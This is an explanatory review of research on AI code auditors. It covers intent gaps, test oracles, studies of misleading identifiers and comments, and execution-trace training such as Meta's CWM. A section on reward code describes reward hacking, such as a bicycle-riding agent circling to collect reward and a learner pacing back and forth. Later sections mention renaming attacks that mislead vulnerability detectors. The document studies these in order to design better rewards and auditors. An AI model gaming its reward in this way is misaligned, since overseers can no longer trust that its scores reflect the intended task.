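# Training AI to Audit Code, Contracts and Reward Functions by What They Do Rather Than What They Were Meant to Do

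## What does it mean to audit a system by its literal behaviour?

To audit a computer system is to examine it and report where its behaviour is wrong or dangerous. The auditor may be a person or, increasingly, a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Auditors examine ordinary programs, smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that hold and pay out money by fixed rules) and reward functions (formulas that score an AI system's actions while it trains). A computer follows each of these exactly as written, which may not be what its author wanted.

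Auditing by literal behaviour means starting from what the text makes the computer do on a given input, and treating names, comments and stated purpose as claims to check. Security specialists have long valued a similar habit. The essay *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* describes the hacker's outlook as an extreme reductionism that ignores a system's surface abstractions and looks at the parts underneath. Researchers have more recently asked whether AI models can learn to work this way and whether doing so makes them better auditors, but the literature is scattered.

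### Behaviour, specification and intent

The literal behaviour of a program is what it does on a given input. Its intended behaviour is what the author or user wanted, whether or not anyone wrote that down. A specification is a written statement of intended behaviour, such as a protocol standard, a page of documentation or a task description. In 2018, DeepMind drew much the same distinction between "ideal", "design" and "revealed" specifications, which Analytics India Magazine glosses as the wishes, the blueprint and the behaviour. The security researcher Dullien used "intended machine" for what a software author sets out to build.

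A leap-year function shows how code, its specification and its author's intent can differ. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If the documentation gives the whole rule but the code checks only for divisibility by 4, the two disagree about 1900, which is an ordinary bug. If the documentation also stops at "divides by 4", it agrees with the code, but both differ from what the author wanted, and an auditor who compares them finds nothing. If the code is right and the documentation leaves out the century rule, the auditor finds a mismatch, but the error is in the documentation.

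Real requests are often looser than this. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses "intent gap" for the distance between what a user means and what a program does. The paper's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, a program that keeps one copy of each number returns 1, 2, 3, 4, while one that drops every repeated number returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs fit the request, and a language model will typically write the first without asking which is meant. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) collects 20 families of such cases, each with two working programs that differ on a rule the description leaves open, such as whether to keep a final chunk that is shorter than the requested size.

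A formal specification can still fail to capture what the user wants. Lahiri gives the example of a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and ruled out repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Yet a useless program that always returned an empty result would have satisfied it. Only the user can decide whether a specification is the right one, even when a machine can check the code against it.

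### Describing and judging

An auditor therefore works out what the system does, then decides whether that is wrong. Literal reading accomplishes only the first step. "For 1900 the function returns true" is a complete and accurate description, but it doesn't establish whether returning true is wrong.

The verdict comes from an oracle, the software tester's word for whatever decides that an observed behaviour is wrong, such as a crash, a failed test, a violated property or a person's opinion. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies and sorts their oracles into seven categories, according to the source of authority one would cite if somebody challenged the verdict. Its running example is also a leap-year function, and it is useful to check a faulty version, which returns true for 1900, against all seven.

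| Source of the verdict | Does it catch the fault? |
|---|---|
| The current code, or tests that record what it does | No, because the code agrees with itself |
| A written specification | Yes, if the document includes the rule for centuries |
| A separate implementation | Yes, unless it has the same fault |
| An earlier version of the code | Only if the earlier version was right |
| Criteria that a person supplies | Yes, if the person knows the rule and thinks of 1900 |
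| The model's own knowledge | Yes, if the model recalls the rule and applies it |
| A crash or malformed output | No, because "true" is a well-formed answer |

An auditor that reads code literally, even perfectly, but has nothing else to go on is limited to the first row. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this limit in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. They took 145 past changes to three open-source projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and made small edits that broke the code in ways the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version. Between 8% and 17% of its tests passed on the broken code and would fail once somebody repaired it. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault.

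Some of that gap comes from the procedure. The model had up to six rounds to revise each test until it passed on the code it was given, and the tools that the experiment imitates discard any test that still fails. The few tests that exposed a fault were among these failing tests, which the researchers kept in order to look for faults. When the code serves as its own oracle, meaning that its current behaviour is taken as correct, a test that accurately describes a fault also requires the code to keep it. The figures are good evidence of this effect but poor evidence of how well the model understood the code.

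An auditor can also report a fault that isn't one, and running the code does not rule out such false positives. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) describes results that agree with one another but still mislead, because the input lies outside the written contract. For example, the leap-year function will return something for the year 7.5, but its contract doesn't specify what it should return.

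### A reward that pays for riding in circles

Reward code is the set of tests, graders or formulas that score a model's output during training or evaluation. It shows the difference between what code does and what it was meant to do unusually clearly, because a learning system will find whatever scores highly. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task.

A reward formula might give a learner 1 point for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step away. If the learner starts five steps from the goal, walking straight there earns 5 points and ends the episode. Stepping forward and back for twenty steps earns 10 points, because ten of those steps are towards the goal, and leaves the learner where it began. The two strategies break even at ten steps. After that, pacing earns more, and without a time limit its score can grow indefinitely. A comment above the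 formula that read "reward progress" would fairly describe what the author hoped for but not what the formula does.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this with a learning agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on such rewards, quotes their account. In the first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and "did not punish it for driving away from it". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. (Retellings drift: *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) has the bicycle circling near the goal. The flaw is the same.)

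A reward for reaching the goal does not necessarily stop an agent from going back and forth to collect bonuses. In Klassen's small example, each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1, and enough round trips earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal.

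Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs of this sort to a common cause and worked out which bonuses are safe. Assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for a move from s to s′ pay the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts future reward. In the walking example, set γ to 1 and let the potential be minus the distance to the goal. A step closer pays 1 and a step away now costs 1. The straight walk still earns 5, while pacing earns nothing, because around any closed loop the differences cancel. The general argument is short. If Q(s, a) is the best total reward obtainable after taking action a in state s, adding the bonus turns it into Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved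 that any other form of bonus may change the best strategy, unless one knows more about the task.

An auditor who computed 5 for walking and 10 for pacing would have finished describing the behaviour. To call it a flaw, the auditor must also know that the author wanted the learner to arrive. The same numbers would be fine for a sentry who is supposed to pace up and down. DeepMind (2020), in an account of AI systems that satisfy the letter of a specification, placed unexpected solutions on a spectrum. An agent's unwanted solution of flipping a Lego block is at one end, and Move 37, AlphaGo's surprising and pivotal move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, is at the other. DeepMind conceded that it had no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

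### Reading, predicting and running

An auditor can find out what code does in three ways. The first is to read the code and form a general account of its behaviour, which in principle covers every input. The second is to pick one input and predict the execution line by line, working out what value each variable takes. The third is to run the code and observe what it does. An execution trace is a step-by-step record of the lines that ran and the values the variables held.

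Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs tried. Fuzzing runs it on a very large number of generated inputs, which a small program called a harness feeds to the code under test. Fuzzing has found many real faults, but it still covers only a sample of the possible inputs. As Lahiri notes, only a proof covers them all, and a proof needs a specification to check the program against.

A model can predict what a program will do without a working installation, but habit can lead it to the wrong answer. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave eleven language models small programs and the formal rules of the programming language, then asked for the final values of the variables. The best accuracy under the usual rules was about 90%. They then changed the rules so that, for example, the plus sign meant subtraction. With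 such changes and more complex programs, accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points, even though the models had been given the new rules. Models newer than these 2025 systems may well do better, but the error still matters because a plus sign is in effect a short name, and the models followed its usual meaning instead of the stated rule, which a computer running the program would have followed.

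### What names and comments are good for

Names and comments are often an auditor's best surviving evidence of what code was meant to do. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, observes that programmers write method names and header comments so that others can understand a function without reading its code. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites an ethnographic study in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names over comments. A function that returns true for every year divisible by four is correct if it is named "divisibleByFour" but faulty if it is named "isLeapYear", because 1900 was not a leap year.

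They therefore belong in the judging step, and they cause problems when they influence the describing step. Feitelson recounts an experiment he ran with Avidan on six real functions from utility libraries. Some programmers saw the original variable names, while others saw a, b, c and so on. For three of the functions, the names made no significant difference to how long people needed. Several people made mistakes, all of them while working with the original names. Six functions is a small sample, but the result is uncomfortable because presumably nobody had chosen those names to deceive.

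Some designers of AI auditors hide developers' claims from the model. *SPLASH* (2026), a method for finding security faults in generated code, blanks out all comments before a model scores the program, because a comment such as "prevent path traversal" would let the model read the developer's claim in place of the code. How much this matters for current models is disputed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports work in which isolating code from unverifiable comments helped more than instructing models to distrust the comments, but it also reports a test by Thornton on 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on frontier models.

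### Scoring an auditor

Comparisons of auditors use precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that are reported. Suppose 20 out of 100 functions are faulty, and an auditor flags 30, 15 of them correctly. Precision is 15 out of 30, or 50%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. An auditor who flagged all 100 would have perfect recall but only 20% precision, so high recall alone doesn't show that an auditor is good.

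In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to look for vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can use to cause harm). They kept the code fixed but varied its supposed author, the framing of the task and the conclusion of an earlier analysis. These changes shifted the verdicts of all eight models. Alarming context generally raised recall, but it raised the rate of false alarms by nearly as much, so precision hardly changed. Measuring only recall would have shown an improvement, even though models often switched their verdict to "vulnerable" without being able to identify the actual vulnerability.

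Better auditors matter more as AI systems write more of the code. Lahiri complains that models now produce code faster than people can review it, and that in many cases nobody reads it at all. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise AI work they could not check unaided. A reliable account of what a program does would help, though someone would still have to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

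No public project appears to train a general auditor that reports literal behaviour across programs, contracts and reward code. The evidence comes from several separate lines of work, including code comprehension studies, models trained on execution traces, fuzzing and bug-finding competitions, comparisons of implementations with their specifications, contract audits, and searches for flawed reward code in current training sets. These use different oracles to decide what counts as a finding. A fuzzer may count crashes, while a contract auditor counts ways to lose money, so a recall of 75% in one line of work is not directly comparable to 75% in another.

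## Do language models judge code by what it does or by its names and comments?

Changing a program's names is a clean way to find out whether a reader follows the code or its labels. Suppose a programmer renames the function "isLeapYear" to "func0" everywhere it appears, and its variable "year" to "var0". The computer uses names only to tell one variable or function from another. If every mention changes together and no two things end up sharing a name, the program returns the same result as before for every input. An auditor who reports literal behaviour should therefore give the same report both times. (There are exceptions, such as programs that look up a variable by a name stored as text, and careful experiments leave those names alone.)

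Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, ran an early version of this test on GraphCodeBERT, a small model that predates today's chatbots. Given an English description, the model had to rank the matching piece of code above 999 others. Its score was the mean reciprocal rank, an average over all queries that counts 1 for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. On Java code, the score fell from 70.4% to about 17% when the researchers replaced every name with either random strings or real names in the wrong places. Its score fell much less, from 94.9% to between 85% and 87%, on a different task, which was to recognise when two pieces of code do the same job.

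The difference is unsurprising because search queries are in English and names supply much of the English in a program. Replacing them removes much of what the model can match to the query. A lower score after renaming may mean that names misled the model, or only that the model lost a useful clue.

### Missing names and misleading names

In September 2026, Shen, Xi and colleagues published Face/Off, a test that can distinguish these two explanations. They prepared each program with four sets of names: the originals, close alternatives, neutral placeholders, and misleading names borrowed from an unrelated program. They renamed only things that the program defined, and they checked that its structure had not changed. The table gives illustrative names for a leap-year function, along with the test results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

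| Names | Example | Does this description match? | Which of two descriptions matches? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | isLeapYear | 88.3% | 99.0% |
| Close alternative | checkLeapDate | 84.7% | Not reported |
| Neutral | func0 | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| Misleading | sortByPrice | 67.9% | 76.1% |

In the first task, the model saw a snippet and one description and said whether they matched. Almost all of the decline came from rejecting correct descriptions. With misleading names, GPT-4o-mini still rejected 97% of the wrong descriptions but accepted only 39% of the correct ones. Even with the original names, it accepted only 77% of the correct ones, so the task also measures how strictly a model defines a match.

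The second task avoids that problem because the model must choose between two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the program that supplied the misleading names. Neutral names did not lower GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. It still answered correctly 99% of the time, so the code alone gave it enough information. With misleading names, it chose wrongly in almost a quarter of cases. Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also lost almost no accuracy with neutral names, but lost 20 to 25 percentage points with misleading ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, dropped from 92.8% to 52.4%, about what it would get by guessing. This is the study's best evidence that wrong names can make a model misjudge code it can otherwise read.

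In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. It did so correctly when the names were neutral. When the function was named "even_odd_count", the model wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although the line it had to continue from was already computing an average. Across all the completion problems, the four models solved between 17% and 34% fewer problems with misleading names than with the original ones. Neutral names had a much smaller effect, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them than with the originals.

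A function's name appears to matter most. When Shen and colleagues replaced one name at a time, changing the function's name damaged the models' summaries more than changing the name of a parameter or local variable, even though a function's name usually occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had found the same ordering in their Java search task.

Names mattered much less when nearby code determined the answer. As a control, Shen and colleagues asked three models for the types of 317 variables, such as text, a whole number or a list. The surrounding lines established each type, for example by setting the variable to a piece of quoted text. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% with the original names, 79.5% with neutral ones and 84.9% with names that suggested a different type. No model's score changed significantly when the names were changed. The models therefore do not follow names regardless of the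 surrounding code. But the control provides little evidence about an auditor's difficult cases, which a single nearby line can seldom settle.

### Prompting and retraining

Shen and colleagues then tried to stop models from relying on names. One method showed the model examples of misleadingly named code with correct answers. Another told it that the names might be unreliable and asked it to replace them with neutral ones before answering. Both recovered some of the lost performance when models summarised misleadingly named code, and had little effect on ordinary code. Even combined, they did not close the gap.

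The other remedy was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on examples of a particular task. The researchers trained three small models to summarise code, using either ordinary code or the same code with neutral names. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much their wording overlaps with that of a human-written summary, on a scale of 0 to 100.

DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the largest of the three, scored 22.2 with original names and 12.3 with misleading ones after training on ordinary code. After training on anonymised code, it scored 20.7 and 16.0. The gap shrank from 9.9 points to 4.8, and by roughly half for the other two models. All three became somewhat worse at ordinary code. Training on an even mix of ordinary and anonymised examples preserved more of the ordinary score but lost most of the improvement under misleading names.

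This is close to a direct test of whether training can teach a model to discount names, and it had partial success with a modest drawback. The measure is weak, though. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols of each program into random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, against 18.8 for the intact programs and 12.8 for intact programs with misleading names. A score that stays this high after scrambling depends heavily on vocabulary, so it is poor evidence of whether the retrained models understood behaviour any better. The researchers also did not test whether those models found more faults. Training on execution traces, by contrast, gives a model behaviour to learn from instead of only taking names away.

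The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026. The four large ones in the main comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to work through a problem at length before answering, as reasoning models are.

### Newer models on short programs

Predicting a program's output tests literal reading more directly than summarising the program does, because the answer requires no judgement about purpose. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave models small Python functions and asked for the exact result on a given input. They then replaced the names with common ones from popular software projects, which looked natural but were unrelated to the function. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from 99.2% to 98.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to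 75.8%.

GPT-5.2's large drop in score may not come from trusting names, because other changes lowered its score just as much. It scored 76.4% when the researchers rearranged the syntax but kept the names, and 79.6% when they changed only the input. Adding instructions about data types and errors to the prompt lowered its score on the original questions to 76.2%. Reliance on names can't explain a failure on the same program with a new input. Familiarity with the published benchmark would fit the pattern better, though Spiess and colleagues did not establish the cause.

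A small reasoning model showed the bias more clearly. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 short functions. The model predicted the output correctly 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative names and 51.8% with misleading ones. So the pattern from Face/Off's two-description task also appears in a model that reasons before answering, at least at this size.

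Fifty computer science students had earlier worked on the same 20 functions. Under misleading names, beginners' scores fell from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced group's rose from 40% to 56%. The groups were small, so the rise may well be noise, but there is no sign that misleading names hurt the experienced students.

Program length also seems to matter. Thimmaiah and colleagues, whose altered rules made a plus sign mean subtraction, also tried replacing familiar operators with symbols from a rare ancient script. On short programs, GPT-5-mini scored 99% to 100% under the normal rules, at least 94% with the unfamiliar symbols, and 79% when familiar symbols had swapped meanings. As with names, misleading symbols did more harm than unfamiliar ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro still scored 97% or 98% on short programs with swapped meanings. On long, machine-generated programs, the swap lowered its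 score from 69% to 39% or 26%, depending on how the researchers wrote out the rules. Gemini 3 Pro's consistent performance on functions of a few lines may not carry over to real software either.

### Finding faults in renamed code

Auditing requires more than predicting outputs, and the results on it conflict. In *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models*, Johnson, Fomina and colleagues (2025) renamed the variables, methods and classes in more than 2,000 Java test cases. GPT-5's F1 score (a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are) fell from 0.87 to 0.84, and the older GPT-4o's fell from 0.74 to 0.69. The reasoning model o3-mini stayed at 0.86.

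On these figures, plain renaming has little effect on a strong model. But *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools that includes its own experiments, reports that renaming misled every vulnerability detector tested, including the full o3 model and Claude 4. A detector's accuracy on unaltered code did not predict how well it would withstand renaming. The most likely reason the results differ is that Johnson and colleagues made basic name changes, whereas the *SoK* experiments used attacks designed to push the model towards a wrong verdict.

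An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on hardware designs. Renaming raised one model's overall accuracy by 9.8 points, but 19.5% of the answers it had previously got right became wrong. The neutral names presumably removed misleading hints from some designs and useful ones from others. Similar changes could underlie o3-mini's steady 0.86. This matters for auditing because the model might miss a fault it had previously found after a harmless edit to the code.

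The most recent and least reassuring evidence comes from *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools. Each agent received an entire codebase with a known vulnerability and had to produce an input that made the program crash. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code and 23.3% after its names were replaced with confusing ones. Reformatting the code made little difference.

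Success here is determined by a crash, so wording or strictness cannot explain the lost successes. But some of them may not be due to misreading code. An agent in a large codebase relies on names to decide which files to open, so bad names could send it to the wrong place before it has misjudged any code. Zhu and colleagues did not separate these two effects for renaming.

The agent could undo much of the damage by rewriting the code before searching it. When it knew which kind of edit the researchers had made, this recovered an average of 25.9 percentage points for artificial edits such as renaming. The method resembles the neutral-naming prompt in Face/Off but worked better here. It may not always be reliable, because the rewriter can also be misled. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that the model kept wrong but plausible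 names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

By contrast, *Capture the Flags* (2026) reports that renaming everything in a set of security puzzles had little effect on how many the agents solved. The puzzles were simple, which may partly explain why this result differs from the other findings.

### Edits that leave the names alone

Names are not the only part of code that can change without affecting its behaviour. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?*, planted faults in 1,307 Java and Python programs, for instance by making a loop stop one step early. They told nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, what each program should do and asked which line was wrong. When a model found the fault, they edited the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. In 78% of these cases, the model no longer found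 the fault.

That number probably overstates the effect of the edits. The second round included only faults that a model had just found, and a model that answers inconsistently would miss some of those on a second try even if the program were unchanged. The comparison between kinds of edit is more informative. Dead code (lines that never run or have no effect) did the most harm, and misleading variable names did the least. This result does not necessarily contradict Face/Off, because Haroon and colleagues supplied a specification, so the models had less need to guess a program's purpose from its labels. Their renaming edit also changed only variable names, not the more influential function names.

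Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, dealt with inconsistency more carefully. They asked agents, using models that included Claude Opus 4.5, to repair a reported problem in a software project. They ran each agent 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 altered versions, then compared the success rates. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points, and only 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark showed a statistically significant decline.

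This is a far milder result than the 78%, and I would trust it more as an estimate of what ordinary edits do to repair agents. It is only weak evidence about misleading names, because renaming was just one of 14 kinds of edit and it replaced local variables with synonyms. The agents also started from a written description of the problem, which an auditor searching for unknown faults doesn't have. Even so, on one of the two benchmarks, the edits raised the cost of successful repairs in every combination, by between 4% and 23%.

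Vulnerability searches again fared worse. Zhu and colleagues collected common edits from the histories of real software projects, such as moving repeated code into a shared function, and excluded edits that only changed names. Applying these edits lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 63.3% to an average of 36.8%. Rewriting the code before the search recovered only 3.5 percentage points, even when the agent knew what kind of edit to expect, and quadrupling the budget did not restore the original rate. An auditor trained to ignore names would still have this problem, because the edits changed more than names.

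### Comments

Comments seem to influence models that review code less than names do. For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, and gave eight models versions with and without misleading comments. The five commercial models found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities in uncommented code, and the three open models found 53% to 72%. Misleading comments changed these rates by no more than about 5 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

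Thornton contrasts this with *CodeCrash*, a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which misleading text in code, including names and comments, lowered performance on general code reasoning by 23.2% on average. He suggests the results differ because reviewers can recognise many vulnerabilities as familiar patterns in the code, which a comment does not easily override.

Thornton also tried deleting every comment before the review. Detection rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat, the weakest of the commercial models. He concludes that deleting comments removes context that weaker models need. The evidence for this is thin, because DeepSeek Chat's results with and without misleading comments also differed by four percentage points, and his own test found that difference compatible with chance. Zhu and colleagues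 saw a similarly small change when they removed comments from whole codebases, with GPT-5.6 Sol falling from 63.3% to 58.3%.

A larger gap in the experiment is that every program contained a vulnerability and Thornton did not measure false positives, so his figures give recall but not precision. Comments might still lead a reviewer to report faults that do not exist, or to dismiss a subtle fault in a large project. A reviewer that deletes all comments also loses possible clues to real bugs, because when a comment and the code disagree, the comment may be right.

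### How much of the bias remains in strong models?

Strong reasoning models no longer seem to depend much on helpful names in short programs. It is much more doubtful that they can avoid being misled by false names in large programs. GPT-5.6 Sol's fall to 23.3% is too big to dismiss, but it comes from one model on selected tasks that it could already solve in their original form, and poor navigation may explain part of the fall.

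None of these studies repeated Face/Off's choice between two descriptions with a current reasoning model, which would be a direct check. That design separates the effect of a missing clue from that of a false one, and it doesn't require the model to navigate a codebase. The studies also didn't fine-tune a large reasoning model on anonymised code and then measure its precision and recall as an auditor. It is therefore unknown whether this partial remedy, which worked on small models, would help a strong model find faults or deprive it of the legitimate information that names provide. The experiments used ordinary software and hardware designs, so it is also unknown whether a reassuring name on a smart contract or a reward function would mislead a current model in the same way.

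## Can a model be trained to predict what code will do?

Fine-tuning on anonymised code makes a model rely less on names, but it doesn't show the model what the code does. To show that, researchers run a program, record its execution trace, and train a model to reproduce the trace from the program's text.

Take the faulty leap-year function again, here as three lines of Python. The percent sign gives the remainder after division.

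```
def isLeapYear(year):
    remainder = year % 4
    return remainder == 0
```

If somebody runs it on the year 1900, the trace looks like this:

| Line about to run | Variables at that moment |
|---|---|
| def isLeapYear(year) | year = 1900 |
| remainder = year % 4 | year unchanged |
| return remainder == 0 | year unchanged, remainder = 0 |
| (end) | the function returns True |

The last row is "True", although the function's name suggests "False" for 1900. In training, the model sees the function and the start of the trace, and predicts the rest one token (often a word or part of a word) at a time. To do this, it has to work out which line runs next and how that line changes the variables. The training software compares each prediction with the recorded trace and adjusts the model to make the correct continuation more likely. Running the program supplies the correct answers, so nobody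 has to label the data. A loop adds rows on every pass, so a short program can have a very long trace.

The idea of having a model write out a program's intermediate states before giving its result goes back to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). Language models at the time were bad at giving the result directly, even when the program solved a task they could solve themselves. *Show Your Work* attributes this partly to the fixed amount of computation a model can do before it answers. Writing out the intermediate states gives the model more computation and a place to keep interim results. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on 400 small artificial programs and tested it on 200 others. It got 20% right when it had to answer directly and 41.5% when it wrote out the intermediate states first.

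In the first experiment on programs written by people, both models were trained on 374 tasks. The model that traced a program's execution before giving its output got 5% right, and the model that gave the output directly got 10%. Tracing did better only with more training data, including traces of programs that the model had written itself.

### Meta's Code World Model

Meta later tried the same idea with far more data. In *CWM*, Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) describe Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model that researchers can download. They traced more than 120 million Python functions from online sources, using inputs generated by fuzzing and by another language model. They added about 70,000 traces of programming contest solutions, and traces of the tests in more than 21,000 software repositories. Some of the contest solutions were incorrect, which is useful for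 auditing because the trace of an incorrect program shows what it does rather than what it was supposed to do.

They also had another model rewrite many of the traces as step-by-step descriptions in ordinary English. They discarded any description whose final answer differed from the real output, which left about 75 million.

Meta introduced the traces in the middle of CWM's training. The model first learned from 8 trillion tokens of general text and code. A second stage added 5 trillion tokens, 30% of which were traces and recordings of AI agents working in live software environments. Meta then fine-tuned the model on instructions and worked reasoning, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving contest, mathematics and software problems. The traces came before these last stages so that the model would already know how programs behave when it started learning to solve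 tasks.

To measure what the traces contributed, Copet and colleagues trained smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. On CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, adding traces raised accuracy at predicting a function's output from 44.6% to 73.9%. Accuracy at finding an input that produces a given output rose from 45.8% to 51.5%. But the traces did not help these models repair real software. Their success rate on a standard repair benchmark was 18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them, and it rose to 22.1% only when the researchers added the agent recordings.

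### Literal traces and reasoning in words

CWM can predict an output by writing a full trace, by reasoning in ordinary language, or by answering without writing any steps. The table gives its accuracy on CruxEval before and after reinforcement learning.

| How CWM answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, from an ordinary prompt | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Directly, in trace format | 59.1% | 58.1% |
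| With a full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| With reasoning in words | 83.3% | 94.3% |

In the finished model, a full trace took about 497 tokens on average, compared with about 1,164 for reasoning in words, but it gave about twice as many wrong answers.

The "before" column shows that simulating code line by line scored higher than reasoning about it in words until reinforcement learning began. That stage rewarded reasoning in words but not predicting traces, and only the reasoning improved. Some of the final gap therefore probably comes from practice, not from line-by-line simulation being a worse way to understand code.

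A weakness of the format is that it moves one line at a time, however much work the line contains. In one example, the first line of a function found the position of a letter in the word "hosu", subtracted a third of the word's length (rounded down) and replaced any negative result with zero. The correct value was 0, but CWM's trace gave 1. Every later step built on that mistake, and the final answer was "osu" instead of "hosu". When CWM reasoned in words, it worked out each part of the line separately and got the right answer.

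CWM can also make mistakes when it reasons in words. In another example, a loop kept inserting copies of a list's items into the same list. Reasoning in words, CWM took the fourth item to be 3 when it was 1, then double-checked its work and repeated the mistake. Its trace, which had to record the list after every change, was correct. A trace is also easier to check, because each row can be compared with a real run.

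All the functions in CruxEval are called "f", so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model would resist a misleading function name, which matters for auditing. Copet and colleagues did not test CWM on misleading names either.

### Predicting whether a program stops

A program that doesn't stop never produces a complete trace, so no finite recording can show that it runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

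Copet and colleagues tested CWM on 230 small Python programs. Half of them stop on every input, and half run forever on at least one. For each program, the model had to either say that it always stops or give an input on which it doesn't. The researchers checked such an input by running the program on it and seeing whether it was still running after five seconds.

When it reasoned in words, CWM was right about 94% of the time. In one case it worked through a helper function for the inputs 1 to 6, noticed that the result was always 1, and argued that the same must hold for every positive number. That conclusion goes beyond simulating a run because it covers inputs the model never tried.

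Trace training does not seem to explain the high score. Qwen3-32B, a model of the same size trained without Meta's traces, also reached 94%. When the models answered directly, CWM scored 37% and Qwen 49%, while always answering "it stops" would have scored 50%.

Copet and colleagues also warn that real software has hundreds or thousands of loops that stop for every one that doesn't. Suppose a model is right 94% of the time on both kinds, and an auditor runs it on 1,000 loops that stop and one that doesn't. The model will probably flag the loop that doesn't stop, along with about 60 false positives.

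In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) used a harder set of 2,328 C programs from an annual competition for verification software. They sampled ten answers for each program and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. Scored this way, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third, behind a specialised tool called PROTON. CWM came just below UAutomizer, the tool that finished second in the competition.

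The competition also requires a model that reports an endless run to describe the path the program follows, in a form another tool can check. GPT-5 did this successfully for only 41% of the endless programs it correctly identified, and CWM for 31%. Most of the failed descriptions had an acceptable format but were wrong about the program. An auditor using these models would often get a correct warning without valid proof. The models also did worse on longer programs, and their errors were concentrated in concurrent programs, where several parts run at the same time.

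### Where the simulated run breaks

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that CWM's mistakes disproportionately involved strings, which are pieces of text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs in CruxEval but 73% of the wrong predictions. On HumanEval, another benchmark of short functions, they made up 17% of the outputs and 44% of the failures. CWM often went wrong on routine operations such as trimming characters from the end of a string or splitting it at a separator.

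To check that the programs' structure wasn't to blame, Rahmani chained simple functions so that each worked on the previous one's result. With chains of five functions on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string data, CWM got all 70 examples right. With strings, it got 75% right for chains of two and only 25% for chains of five. Rahmani had kept only string functions that CWM handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If mistakes were independent, chains of five would succeed about 79% of the time, so something about chaining them lowered accuracy.

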